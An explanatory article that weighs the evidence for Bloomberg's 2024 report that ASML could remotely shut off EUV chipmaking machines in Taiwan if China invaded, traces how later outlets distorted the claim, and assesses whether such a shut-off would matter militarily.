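# Reported remote kill switches for ASML and TSMC chipmaking machines

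## What Bloomberg reported in May 2024

On 21 May 2024 Bloomberg News reported that ASML and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) could disable the world's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML is the Dutch company that builds the machines. TSMC makes chips for other firms and owns more of the machines than anyone else. Bloomberg's sources, all anonymous, described a remote shut-off, meaning that someone elsewhere could stop a machine with a command or a change to its software. Most of the press has called it a "kill switch", which suggests a purpose-built device, though none of Bloomberg's sources described one.

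The article appeared the day after Taiwan inaugurated a new president, Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing had called an "instigator of war". Diederik Baazil, Cagan Koc and Jordan Robertson wrote it with four colleagues. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) has the original headline and opening paragraphs. TechCentral, a South African technology site, republished the fullest text, and the Taipei Times ran most of the article.

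### The machines and the ban on selling them to China

Chip factories, or fabs, build chips in layers, and lithography is the step that prints each layer's pattern. As ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 explains, the machine projects light through or off a patterned plate, shrinks the image and focuses it on a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature the machine can print:

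CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here CD is the size of the feature, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus that light, and k₁ covers the rest of the optics and process. The best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light with an NA of 1.35, so λ/NA is about 143 nanometres. Standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light with an NA of 0.33, so λ/NA is about 41 nanometres and features are roughly three and a half times finer for the same k₁. The newest EUV machines, called "High-NA", have an NA of 0.55, which lowers λ/NA to about 25 nanometres.

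A fab can partly make up the difference by printing one layer in several passes on a DUV machine. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has made seven-nanometre chips that way. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as costly, hard to scale and prone to defects, and says it becomes less competitive at five nanometres and below, where the most advanced AI chips are made.

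ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines because they are very hard to build. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. A laser makes the light by hitting droplets of tin about 50,000 times a second and turning them into plasma. Gilli and colleagues count more than 100,000 components, or some 700,000 including the parts inside the subsystems, from about 5,000 suppliers. They think the hardest part is getting all of these to work together, since each gives off heat or vibration that can push its neighbours out of tolerance. ASML and its suppliers learned how to do that over decades, and much of what they know is not written down. A standard machine costs around $180 million and a High-NA machine around $380 million. China has a prototype built by a team of former ASML engineers, according to a December 2025 Reuters report cited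 in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*.

TSMC became the largest buyer of EUV machines by committing early. Its share of the world's installed machines rose from 42% in 2019, when it began making chips with them, to 56% in 2024, even though Samsung and Intel were also expanding, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*. Bloomberg put ASML's total shipments at more than 200, which would give TSMC more than 110. That is consistent with *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world"), a later book by two of the Bloomberg reporters, Baazil and Koc (2025), which counts more than a hundred machines in Taiwan and none in China.

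China has none because the Dutch government will not license the sale. In 2018 it did give ASML a licence to ship one to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC, and the Trump administration then looked for a way to stop the sale. US rules covered foreign-made equipment only if American parts made up more than 25% of its value, and an audit reportedly found that ASML's machine fell short of that. So the administration pressed the Dutch government instead. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes at least four rounds of talks and an intelligence report that Prime Minister Mark Rutte received during a White House visit in July 2019. The licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

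The ban remains in force, and American pressure continues. In June 2026, after a report that US officials feared an EUV machine had reached China, ASML told Shah and colleagues that it had never shipped one there. In November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that a US bill to restrict ASML's remaining Chinese business went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

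China could get around these licensing rules by invading Taiwan and capturing the machines there. That was the worry behind Bloomberg's story.

### The claims and who made them

Bloomberg's story is several claims with different sourcing, and it helps to set them side by side.

| Claim | Bloomberg's attribution |
|---|---|
| ASML and TSMC "have ways to disable" the machines if China invades | "People familiar with the matter", number not given |
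| US officials privately raised the danger with Dutch and Taiwanese officials | Two people |
| ASML reassured officials, at a meeting with the Dutch government, that it could disable the machines remotely | Two other people |
| The Netherlands ran simulations of an invasion to assess the risks | The same two other people |
| ASML can force a shut-off as part of servicing and updates | "The people", number not given |
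| The machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts | "The people", number not given |
| TSMC does some routine maintenance itself and can get into its own machines' system | None |

At least four people spoke to the reporters, but the central claim rests on two of them, who described a conversation in which ASML told Dutch officials what it could do. The other two described American worries and need not have known anything about how the machines work. The account of the conversation is decent evidence that ASML gave the assurance, but weaker evidence about the machines, because nobody in the article describes a test and a company under steadily tighter export controls had a reason to sound reassuring. The article also omits the date of the meeting, who attended, and whether any of the four sources worked for a company or a government.

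The sources may have had their own motives for the disclosure. Heise online's article *In case China invades Taiwan* interpreted it as a warning to Beijing. That is a guess, but a reasonable one, because a shut-off can deter an invader only if the invader knows about it.

On the day, spokespeople for ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the White House National Security Council and the US Departments of Defense and Commerce did not answer emails. ASML declined again when a technology news site asked, according to TNW's *Chip wars* (2024). None of them denied the story, and a Taiwanese minister later confirmed that the shut-off exists, according to Baazil and Koc.

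### The mechanism, and TSMC's part in it

Bloomberg explained the mechanism in two sentences. It reported that an EUV machine needs regular servicing and updates, and that as part of this ASML "can remotely force a shutoff", which would act as a kill switch. The sources described something ASML could do through its existing maintenance channel, and they did not mention any extra part or any code written for a war.

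A remote shutoff is plausible. ASML describes its lithography systems as a hybrid of hardware and software, and says they could not print the ever-smaller features of advanced chips without the control software it develops. A supplier that can change this software remotely can presumably also use it to stop the machine.

But the article leaves out most of the technical details. It is unclear whether ASML would send a command or load altered software, whether the machine would have to be online at the time, and whether TSMC or an occupying army could disconnect it first. It is also unclear whether a technician on site could restart the machine, so the shut-off might last an afternoon or be permanent.

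Bloomberg gave even less detail about TSMC's part. The headline and opening sentence name both companies, but every detail about a remote shut-off concerns ASML. On TSMC, Bloomberg reported that ASML has joint service contracts with certain customers, who do some of the routine maintenance themselves and so have access to their own machines' system. (ASML says it cannot see its customers' proprietary data.) Bloomberg also quoted Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who told CNN in September 2023 that "Nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave the factory "non-operable".

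Neither shows that TSMC can stop the machines from afar. A company with staff beside a machine and access to its system can switch it off, and that may be all the opening sentence meant by "ways to disable". Liu did not say what would make the factory inoperable. The reporters wrote only that he had "hinted" at machines being out of order.

### How the claim changed in retelling

Other outlets rewrote the story within hours, and many readers met it only in those versions. Several contain claims that Bloomberg never made.

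The most consequential change was to describe ASML's reported ability to shut down machines as a device installed in them. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, wrote that ASML had reportedly "installed a kill switch" in a machine it had sold to TSMC, and that the switch was believed to have been added during routine servicing. Bloomberg's sources had said that servicing gives ASML a way to force a shut-off, not that ASML had used a service visit to install a switch. TNW stayed closer to the original by describing a shutdown through software updates, but it then noted that ASML's machines run on millions of lines of code and speculated that one of those lines might well contain a kill switch. The error was still appearing in August 2026, when Fortune published a book excerpt, *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026). The excerpt cites the May 2024 reporting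 for the statement that ASML "now places a kill switch in its EUV machines". This suggests that ASML deliberately builds the switch into each machine and that the practice is new, but Bloomberg reported neither claim.

Other outlets also misreported who spoke to whom. Bloomberg reported that US officials spoke to Dutch and Taiwanese officials, and that the Dutch government spoke to ASML. Heise online wrote that ASML gave its assurance to the US government. PC Gamer's *The world's largest chipmaker could flip a kill switch* said that US officials talked to both companies. NL Times's *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024) added that TSMC "gave the same assurances", which nothing in Bloomberg's text supports.

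Some outlets changed the meaning of Bloomberg's report even though they reprinted its text. The article under the South China Morning Post's headline, *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, does not support the claim that TSMC can do this remotely. In Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, an editor changed the opening from companies that "have ways to disable" the machines to "Plans are in place". The ability to disable the machines does not imply a plan to do so, and Bloomberg did not report who would give the order or what would trigger it.

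Techzine's *ASML chip machines can be remotely disabled* wrongly limited the shut-off to High-NA machines, at about €350 million each, whereas Bloomberg had written of the whole EUV line, at more than €200 million each. This cannot be right, because TSMC had no High-NA machines yet. Techzine's own *TSMC doesn't need latest ASML machine yet* had reported that Intel was receiving all of them. An ASML spokesperson confirmed on 6 June that TSMC would get its first later that year (van Gerven, *ASML to ship high-NA tool to TSMC this year*, 2024), and it reportedly arrived in September (TrendForce, *AI Chip Demand Spurs TSMC's High-NA EUV Deployment*, 2024). Techzine did better than most in telling readers that the function was not necessarily meant only for an invasion and could also be used for maintenance.

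Bloomberg mentioned AI only as one use for the chips, but *ASML Can Remotely Disable EUV Lithography to Cripple TSMC* (2024), a machine-written entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, calls the shut-off an "AI-enabled capability".

Bloomberg's two sources said that the Netherlands had run simulations to assess the risks of an invasion. Data Center Dynamics attributed the simulations to ASML. Heise online supposed that switching off the machines "probably" played a role in them, and in 2026 Kumar wrote that the Netherlands used them to evaluate the switch itself. Kumar may be close to right, since Baazil and Koc wrote in their 2025 book that the shut-off features in the war simulations of the governments involved. But the book came out a year after the article that Kumar cites, and even they do not say that anyone has tried the shut-off on a real machine.

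## Is there a remote shut-off? Confirmations, refusals and denials

ASML can probably stop an EUV machine remotely, as long as the machine is connected to ASML. The evidence for this is indirect, and there is no evidence of a device or command designed for an invasion. Neither ASML nor TSMC has publicly confirmed or denied the story. Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "kill switch", which can mean at least three things.

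### Three meanings of "kill switch"

A kill switch could mean code that ASML wrote specifically to disable a machine in an emergency. A serious version would be hard for people at the machine to undo. It might even work without a connection, for instance if the machine needed new permission from ASML every few weeks and stopped when that permission expired.

A remote shut-off could also mean that ASML uses its ordinary service tools to disable a machine. An engineer with remote access might halt the machine as if it had a fault, or send an update that left it unable to print. ASML would not have to build anything in advance, but it would need a live connection and whatever approvals the machine and its owner require. An operator might restart a halted machine in minutes, but repairing damaged control software might require ASML's own engineers.

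There is little reason to doubt that TSMC could shut the machines down itself, since its staff run them and do some of the maintenance. But this has no bearing on whether ASML can stop a machine in Taiwan from the Netherlands.

Bloomberg's sources described only the use of service tools.

### The Taiwanese minister's answer

The closest to an official confirmation came on 23 May 2024, two days after the original report, when a lawmaker asked Taiwan's new technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, about it. "According to today's smart chip manufacturing technology, it can be done," Wu replied, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024). Wu added that the same was true of "whatever industry and machinery, if it is linked online", and that the control included stopping the machine.

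In the quoted remarks, Wu did not mention ASML, say that its machines are linked online, or claim to have heard anything from either company. The answer would apply to any networked factory. Wu also said that "we" can control such machinery, which sounds more like a reference to the factory's operator than to a foreign supplier.

Wu's answer is best taken as a general remark about networked machines. It is consistent with an ordinary remote stop or a shutdown by TSMC, and does not strengthen the case for a purpose-built command. The context could suggest more, since the question was about a specific report on ASML and TSMC, and a minister who knew the report to be wrong could have corrected it or declined to answer. But Wu had been in office for only days, and China was stepping up military exercises around Taiwan that Thursday, which made it a bad time to play down a deterrent.

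Luo Guozhao, the founder of a Chinese tech company, similarly told the state-run Global Times that disabling a lithography machine remotely is not technically difficult. He said many machines have a network link through which the supplier sends upgrades and collects data to diagnose faults, and in an extreme case the supplier could use the same link for sabotage. According to Luo, people in the industry know this but avoid saying so because it would hurt the companies' image. The interview appeared in *美媒:阿斯麦向荷兰政府保证,有能力远程瘫痪台积电* (2024) ("US media: ASML assured the Dutch government it can remotely paralyse TSMC"), by the reporters Ni Hao and Li Xuanmin. Luo had no interest in making a Western deterrent look credible, but the newspaper was presenting the story as proof that Washington treats Taiwan's chip industry as a weapon, and Luo offered no inside knowledge of ASML's design.

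Ni and Li also reported that Chen Binhua, a spokesperson for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office, had complained about American talk of "remotely paralysing TSMC" on 15 May, six days before Bloomberg's article. The idea was already circulating, so some of the people who appear to agree about the shut-off may be repeating one another.

### What the 2025 book adds

Baazil and Koc, two of the reporters on the original 2024 article, later wrote in their Dutch book that ASML employees had told Dutch officials the machine could be stopped remotely if China invaded. The article had attributed this assurance only to ASML. The book is more specific, though the employees could have been software engineers or lobbyists.

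The book's sourcing is somewhat better than the article's. Baazil and Koc say they spoke to more than a hundred people in the governments and companies involved. They also say their important revelations always rest on several sources, never on only one side or on people without direct knowledge. If they kept to that rule here, someone other than the Dutch officials probably supported the account. ASML did not cooperate with the book, so they found their sources inside the company without its help.

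Still, the book and the article are by the same two reporters and seem to describe the same conversation, so they are best counted as one piece of evidence, a little stronger than the article alone. That evidence concerns what ASML's employees told officials. The wording could describe either a purpose-built command or an ordinary remote stop, and the reporters do not explain the mechanism.

Baazil and Koc then write that a Taiwanese minister later "confirmed" the kill switch, perhaps in the hope of deterring China. The minister is presumably Wu. They may well be right about the motive, but "confirmed" is too strong for a remark about any machine that is online. They end their introduction by stating that ASML and TSMC have their emergency plan ready, but don't describe the plan there. English readers will be able to check the account from 14 January 2027, when Scribe publishes *The Machine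 and the Microchip* in Britain.

### The service connection

Stopping a machine remotely through service tools requires a connection to it, and ASML has had such connections with at least some of its customers for about two decades. Jurgen Zijlstra, who joined the company in 1997, began looking for a way to connect to machines remotely in 1999 and introduced a secured system to customers in 2005 or 2006, according to his speaker biography, *Jurgen Zijlstra*, from SEMI, the chip industry's trade association. His stated interest is enabling ASML's first-line engineers to support customers remotely.

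Eduard Gerhardt, a systems engineer at ASML, gave the talk *A World-Wide-Secure-Web* (2025) in December 2025. PDF Solutions, which supplies the secureWISE platform that ASML uses, lists the uses covered in the talk as round-the-clock performance monitoring, predictive maintenance and improving yield (the share of chips that work). These uses depend mainly on data travelling from the machine to ASML, whereas a stop command has to travel from ASML to the machine.

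ASML can also give remote support without remote control. During the pandemic, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries worked with ASML on augmented reality so that engineers in the fab could get ASML's help with manual work. Electronics360 reported that GlobalFoundries was the first customer to allow the cameras this needed. Customers had previously been reluctant to allow cameras in their fabs for fear of exposing their intellectual property.

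### The June 2026 dispute

The clearest evidence that EUV machines in particular are connected to ASML came from a dispute about smuggling. On 19 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told senior ASML executives in a series of meetings that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). US officials believed they had evidence that ASML had shipped EUV-related parts and transport equipment there, but they repeatedly declined to show it, according to The Next Web's *The US says one of ASML's top chip tools is in China*.

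ASML responded with a presentation titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". It listed 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 retired ones, none of them in China. According to Bloomberg's account of the document, relayed in Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*, the machines continuously communicate with ASML, so the company can detect interruptions, abnormal activity and connection problems. Customers also cannot take a machine apart, move it and reinstall it without ASML's direct help, according to the same account.

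The accusation has not been substantiated in public. On 10 July the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, answered questions from parliament in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026). The minister wrote that the authorities act on possible export violations when there is cause, and that there was none at that time. Sjoerdsma would not discuss contacts with individual companies or other countries. In an internal note, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), officials preparing the answer had described Bloomberg's article as sharing "rumours". At the end of July, Gilli and colleagues observed that no supporting evidence had been made public.

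For the shut-off, what matters is the continuous communication. It makes an ordinary remote stop more plausible, because ASML could not send a command to a machine it had no link with. But receiving data from a machine is much easier than disabling it. To disable one, ASML would need all of the following:

- a connection that carries instructions to the machine as well as data from it;
- credentials that the machine accepts;
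- a stop function, or a way to load altered software, that works without approval from someone in the fab;
- some reason why the people in the fab could not simply restart the machine.

The published details of the presentation establish none of these. A company can monitor a machine remotely without being able to shut it off.

ASML's reported statements give a slight reason to doubt the most robust kind of purpose-built command, one that stops an EUV machine when it loses contact with ASML. ASML said it could detect an interruption in the connection, so the connection can be interrupted. If losing contact disabled the machines, ASML could have made the strong point to Lutnick that a smuggled machine would be useless unless it kept reporting to the Netherlands. The points that reached the press were about tracking and logistics instead. But ASML might have kept such a feature quiet, or Bloomberg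 might have left it out.

### Reasons for doubt

No technical document describing a shut-off has become public, nor has a demonstration or a statement by anyone at ASML or TSMC willing to be named. How much this matters depends on the kind of kill switch. If ASML would be misusing its existing service tools, there would be no special feature to document, so one would not expect to find documents. A purpose-built command, however, would have to be written, tested and maintained by engineers on hundreds of machines, in fabs run by several competing chipmakers whose own technicians know the equipment well. It is harder to believe that none of these engineers or technicians would have said anything since the story broke.

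In the original report, TechCentral carried a statement from ASML that it cannot access its customers' proprietary data. This does not rule out a remote shut-off, because a supplier could be unable to see that data, which presumably includes chip designs and production settings, and still be able to halt the machine. The statement does suggest that ASML and its customers have agreed on limits to what ASML can reach, and those limits might also cover commands.

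The strongest doubt is over whether ASML controls the connection. The machines sit in the customer's building, and chipmakers who worried about a camera are unlikely to give a supplier unrestricted access to their most valuable equipment. PDF Solutions advertises "controlled access" as a feature of the platform. ASML says it coordinates maintenance and upgrades with its customers' production schedules, since a stopped machine can cost thousands of euros a minute. In normal times, then, the two companies seem to arrange updates together. Bloomberg's sources said that ASML could "force" a shut-off, which implies that it could act without the customer's consent, but they did not explain how it would do so if the customer had refused the update or unplugged the cable.

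This objection is weaker if TSMC wants the machines stopped, because ASML could then supply the software while TSMC left the connection open. That would still be a remote shut-off, but it would depend on TSMC's cooperation more than the phrase "kill switch" suggests.

### What ASML has denied

ASML and TSMC declined to comment in May 2024. Declining to comment is neither a confirmation nor a denial, though some readers have taken it as one or the other. No direct denial of the shut-off by ASML, TSMC or a former executive of either company appears to be on record in English, Dutch or Chinese.

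The closest candidate is ASML's response to the book, *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), dated 20 November. The company said that it did not endorse the book and had told the authors in writing, before publication, that statements in the book were "highly inaccurate and damaging to our reputation". It specifically rejected the claims that it had offered to act on behalf of any government and that it would break, or had broken, an agreement with the Dutch, US or any other government "consciously and willingly". The rest of the statement is about its compliance with laws and export rules.

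Both denials seem to be about a different part of the book, which NL Times summed up in a headline as a claim that ASML had offered to spy for the United States after breaking a ban on exports to China in 2023. ASML never mentioned the shut-off, Taiwan or the conversation with Dutch officials. Its complaint about inaccuracy was too general to count as a denial of any particular passage.

ASML's denial that it had offered to act for a government might cover any promise to the Dutch government to disable the machines on request. But Baazil and Koc reported only that employees said a remote stop was possible. ASML could have the ability, and have told officials about it, without agreeing to use it.

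ASML does issue precise denials when it wants to. Its denial about China, given to Tom's Hardware in June 2026, covered whole EUV machines and any component, module or equipment specially designed for them. It has not denied the shut-off as precisely, for example by saying that it cannot stop a customer's machine remotely.

ASML has reasons to keep quiet whether or not the story is true. A confirmation would remind chipmakers that their supplier can halt their production. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry association, told Ni and Li that customers around the world would trust ASML less if it had really made such a threat. A denial would contradict what ASML's employees reportedly told the Dutch government, and would reassure anyone in Beijing who was counting on capturing working machines. Still, ASML has a strong commercial motive to correct the story if it is false,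 because its customers have read that it can switch off their factories. Its silence is therefore weak evidence that the story is at least partly true.

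## Would a shut-off matter in an invasion?

A remote shut-off would mainly make TSMC's fabs stop sooner if China captured them. They would probably stop within months anyway for lack of foreign parts, chemicals and engineers. A shut-off could stop them on the first day, but it would leave the machines intact for Chinese engineers to study. Its value therefore depends largely on how long an EUV machine can run without ASML, and the public evidence on that is poor.

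### The case for a shut-off

Baazil and Koc argue that US export controls have made Taiwan a more tempting target. The controls pushed China to develop its own chip industry, so China would lose less if a war cut off Taiwanese chips. China would also gain more from an invasion, because it could seize ASML machines that it is not allowed to buy. Shutting off the machines would take away much of that gain.

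Without a remote shut-off, an occupier could run the fabs on the supplies in stock. According to Baazil and Koc, ASML's machines in Taiwan make about 3,500 of the most advanced chips every minute, or about five million a day. Occupied fabs would make far fewer, since many engineers would have fled or would refuse to work. But the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) puts China's chip output at only 1–2% of the capacity of the US-led industry, so even a few weeks of reduced production could be valuable to Beijing.

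Bombing the fabs would also stop production immediately, but the damage would be permanent. ASML could reverse an ordinary remote stop if the invasion failed, which makes a stop easier to order and the threat of one more believable.

### Why the fabs might stop anyway

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, gave the best-known version of this argument in the CNN interview that Bloomberg later quoted. Bloomberg dated it to September 2023, but CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2022) broadcast the interview on 31 July 2022, and the Taipei Times (2022) reported on it two days later.

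In the full interview, Liu said that a fab depends on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the US for everything from chemicals to spare parts and "engineering software diagnosis". An invader would lose all of that. Liu was describing service withdrawal, meaning the end of the parts, engineers and software support that keep a machine working. Bloomberg took the remark as a hint about disabled machines, but Liu did not mention a switch.

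Taiwan's security chief, Chen Ming-tong, made the same case to lawmakers on 12 October 2022. Bloomberg had reported five days earlier that the White House had a contingency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its plants. According to Taiwan News, Chen said nobody needed to destroy the plants because they could not make advanced chips without foreign suppliers such as ASML.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* applies the argument to the rest of the fab. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make machines that every advanced fab needs to deposit thin layers of material or find tiny defects. The US government could forbid these companies to help, and they can leave quickly. When the US tightened its export rules in October 2022, all three stopped supplying the affected Chinese customers within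 about a week and began pulling their staff out of the fabs of YMTC, a Chinese memory-chip maker.

If all this is right, a shut-off is redundant. Richard Gordon, a former vice president at the research firm Gartner, asked "so why bother disabling it?" in The Register's *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests*. Andrew Buss of IDC, another research firm, agreed that the machines would probably "not last long" without their manufacturers.

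Liu and Chen both had reasons to say this whether or not it was true. They wanted Beijing to think an invasion would not be worthwhile, and Chen also had to reassure Taiwanese lawmakers that an ally would not bomb the island's most important company. But Gordon and Buss had no such motive, and the dependence on foreign suppliers is real. Their argument is weaker because none of them gave a length of time. "Not long" could mean a week or a year, and a year of production would be very valuable.

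### The case for destroying the fabs

Gordon also pointed out that a kill switch would not keep the equipment out of Chinese hands. Engineers could still take it apart and copy it, which he said is why people talk of booby-trapping it. Baazil and Koc report that, for this reason, Pentagon officials circulated ideas for blowing up TSMC.

The best-known proposal to destroy the fabs is McKinney and Harris's *Broken Nest* (2021), published in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*. It aimed to make China's leaders expect an economic crisis if they invaded. China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020. McKinney and Harris argued that without TSMC's plants, Chinese high-tech industry would halt during the war and suffer for years afterwards. They suggested an "automatic mechanism" that would be triggered once an invasion was confirmed, so that China's leaders could not hope that Taiwan's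 would decide against destroying the plants. They also wanted plans to evacuate the engineers. As a precedent, they cited Sweden's threat to destroy its own iron mines if Nazi Germany invaded.

A remote shutdown would cut China off from TSMC's chips almost as well as explosives would. Destroying the machines would make the loss permanent and keep China from getting the hardware. Losing the chips would hurt China less now than it once would have, because China can no longer buy TSMC's best chips and makes more of its own.

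Taiwan's government rejected the idea. In addition to Chen's answer, the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the military's war games had included no evacuation of TSMC engineers. Three years later, Baazil and Koc wrote that plans to evacuate them do exist, but did not say whose. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objected that Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles, and proposed a chip embargo on China instead. The need for missile chips is a good argument against destroying the fabs early in a war, but it has little force once China holds them, because Taiwan's army would get no chips from them anyway.

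### How long a machine runs without ASML

The best evidence comes from the DUV machines in China. The American Enterprise Institute reports that they need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often does this on site. A machine that misses a service may keep running. But in *USMCA enters annual review, US Mexico trade rules face renegotiation*, TrendForce expects a loss of maintenance to hurt efficiency, yield and capacity use over time. It adds that Chinese fabs could stockpile parts or hire other firms, though those firms would struggle to replace the precision components and proprietary software.

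Nobody knows how well withdrawing service would work, because ASML has never fully done it. By April 2024, the US was pressing the Dutch to end the service, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). ASML may still do basic maintenance in China, but not upgrades that would substantially improve a machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*.

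The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to match American export restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If they did not, Washington could apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain US technology. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), under the bill ASML could no longer supply maintenance, software updates or spare parts for the affected machines in China. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), was more cautious, telling parliament in June that servicing might require a licence, which the authorities would normally refuse, and that much would depend on the detailed rules and any exemptions.

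By late November the MATCH Act had been attached to the Senate's defence bill, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, had called the act "disproportionate and unacceptable". *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Jetten would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in December.

The bill's supporters and critics disagree about what Chinese engineers would do with machines that ASML had stopped servicing. The American Enterprise Institute wants service to end because otherwise the machines could run indefinitely. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous writer who claims 30 years in lithography, predicts that a ban would leave Chinese toolmakers free to service about 350 advanced DUV machines and copy them part by part. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, also said the bill would speed up China's development of its own machines (Zhang,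 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, citing Reuters). ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, so it would probably say this anyway. Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, argues instead that continued servicing helps China's toolmakers.

If the critics are right, a captured EUV machine might not stay broken forever either. But EUV machines should be harder to keep running than DUV machines. They are more delicate. The tin used to make their light can contaminate the machine, and their mirrors take months to make and come only from the German company Zeiss. China has also had hundreds of advanced DUV machines to learn on but no EUV machines, so it has few technicians who have maintained an EUV machine and no stock of parts.

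An occupier in Taiwan would have some advantages that a fab in Shanghai lacks. Some of the TSMC staff who do routine maintenance might stay, willingly or not. The island has more than a hundred machines, so the occupier could also strip most of them for parts to keep a few running. As a result, a handful of EUV machines might well keep working for a year or more.

Even with working lithography machines, a fab can operate only until an essential supply runs out. The first to run out might be the light-sensitive coating for the wafers, which comes mostly from Japan. A reasonable guess is that large-scale production would end within months, though the occupier might manage small batches for longer.

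### Cutting the connection

If the shut-off is a command from the Netherlands, China could try to block it by cutting Taiwan's internet cables, or by unplugging the machines once its troops reached a fab. China might cut the cables at the start of the war, in which case ASML would have to send the command before the invasion, based on a warning that might be wrong. In October 2024, for example, China sent 153 aircraft and 17 warships around Taiwan in what turned out to be an exercise lasting about twelve hours. Shutting down over a hundred machines in response would have been expensive.

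A machine that stopped automatically when it lost contact with ASML would avoid this race. But it would also stop whenever an earthquake or a ship's anchor cut the connection, and earthquakes are common in Taiwan. A simpler solution is for TSMC's staff to stop the machines by hand, which requires no connection but does require someone to stay behind.

Cutting the machines' connection to block a shut-off command would not protect China from the withdrawal of service. It would end the remote diagnosis and software support that Liu mentioned, so the machines might fail sooner. At most, blocking the command would let China use a captured fab until something essential ran out. If the defender expects that to happen soon, shutting the machines down early on a doubtful warning is not worth it.

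### What China could learn from a captured machine

Gilli and colleagues think that access to an EUV machine would help Chinese engineers understand its components, its subsystems and some of the choices behind its overall design. They doubt that this would be enough to build a competitive copy. The engineers would still lack ASML's unwritten know-how, its relationships with suppliers and its ability to maintain such a machine.

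China's own EUV project shows that its engineers can learn a great deal from hardware. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype that a team in Shenzhen completed in early 2025. The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk. But Reuters' sources said the project would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML employees on the team.

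The prototype produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by the time of the report. It fills almost an entire factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a bus. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. The bank UBS also doubts that China will match ASML's best machine this decade, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, but it expects China to mass-produce advanced DUV machines within two to five years.

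Capturing TSMC's fabs would help this project more than second-hand parts have. The prototype's main weakness is its optics, and each captured machine would contain a finished set of Zeiss mirrors. Chinese engineers could measure the mirrors or perhaps install them in their own machines, though neither would teach them how to make more. China might also capture people who know how to run the machines, and they could be more useful than the hardware.

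A remote shut-off would not prevent any of this, but might make it harder. @lithos_graphein argues that the most valuable thing about ASML's DUV machines in China is the data they generate while running, because a toolmaker can use it to improve its own designs, and that even the fabs cannot see some of it. If EUV machines are similar, one that will not start is less useful for copying than one that will. Destroying the machines would deny China much more than shutting them off. If preventing reverse engineering were the main goal, wrecking the mirrors would make more sense than blowing up whole fabs.

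### Whether the threat would deter China

McKinney and Harris admit that credibility is the main difficulty with their plan. Taiwan would have to destroy TSMC, its most valuable company, and Beijing might assume that it would not. A shut-off is a more believable threat because it does less lasting harm, and because ASML or the Dutch government might be able to order it without Taipei. Either would still be cutting off ASML's largest EUV customer and everyone who buys TSMC's chips. Once China held the fabs, those buyers would already have lost most of their supply, so a shutdown would do them little further harm. The threat to disable captured fabs is therefore credible, much more so than a threat to disable them at the first sign of an attack.

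Service withdrawal is the most credible threat, since most of it would happen without anyone carrying out a plan. Fighting would close the ports, sanctions would stop the spare parts, and foreign engineers would go home. This limits what a shut-off can add, because a Chinese planner who believes Liu already expects captured fabs to stop soon. Learning that they would stop a few months sooner is unlikely to change the decision to invade.

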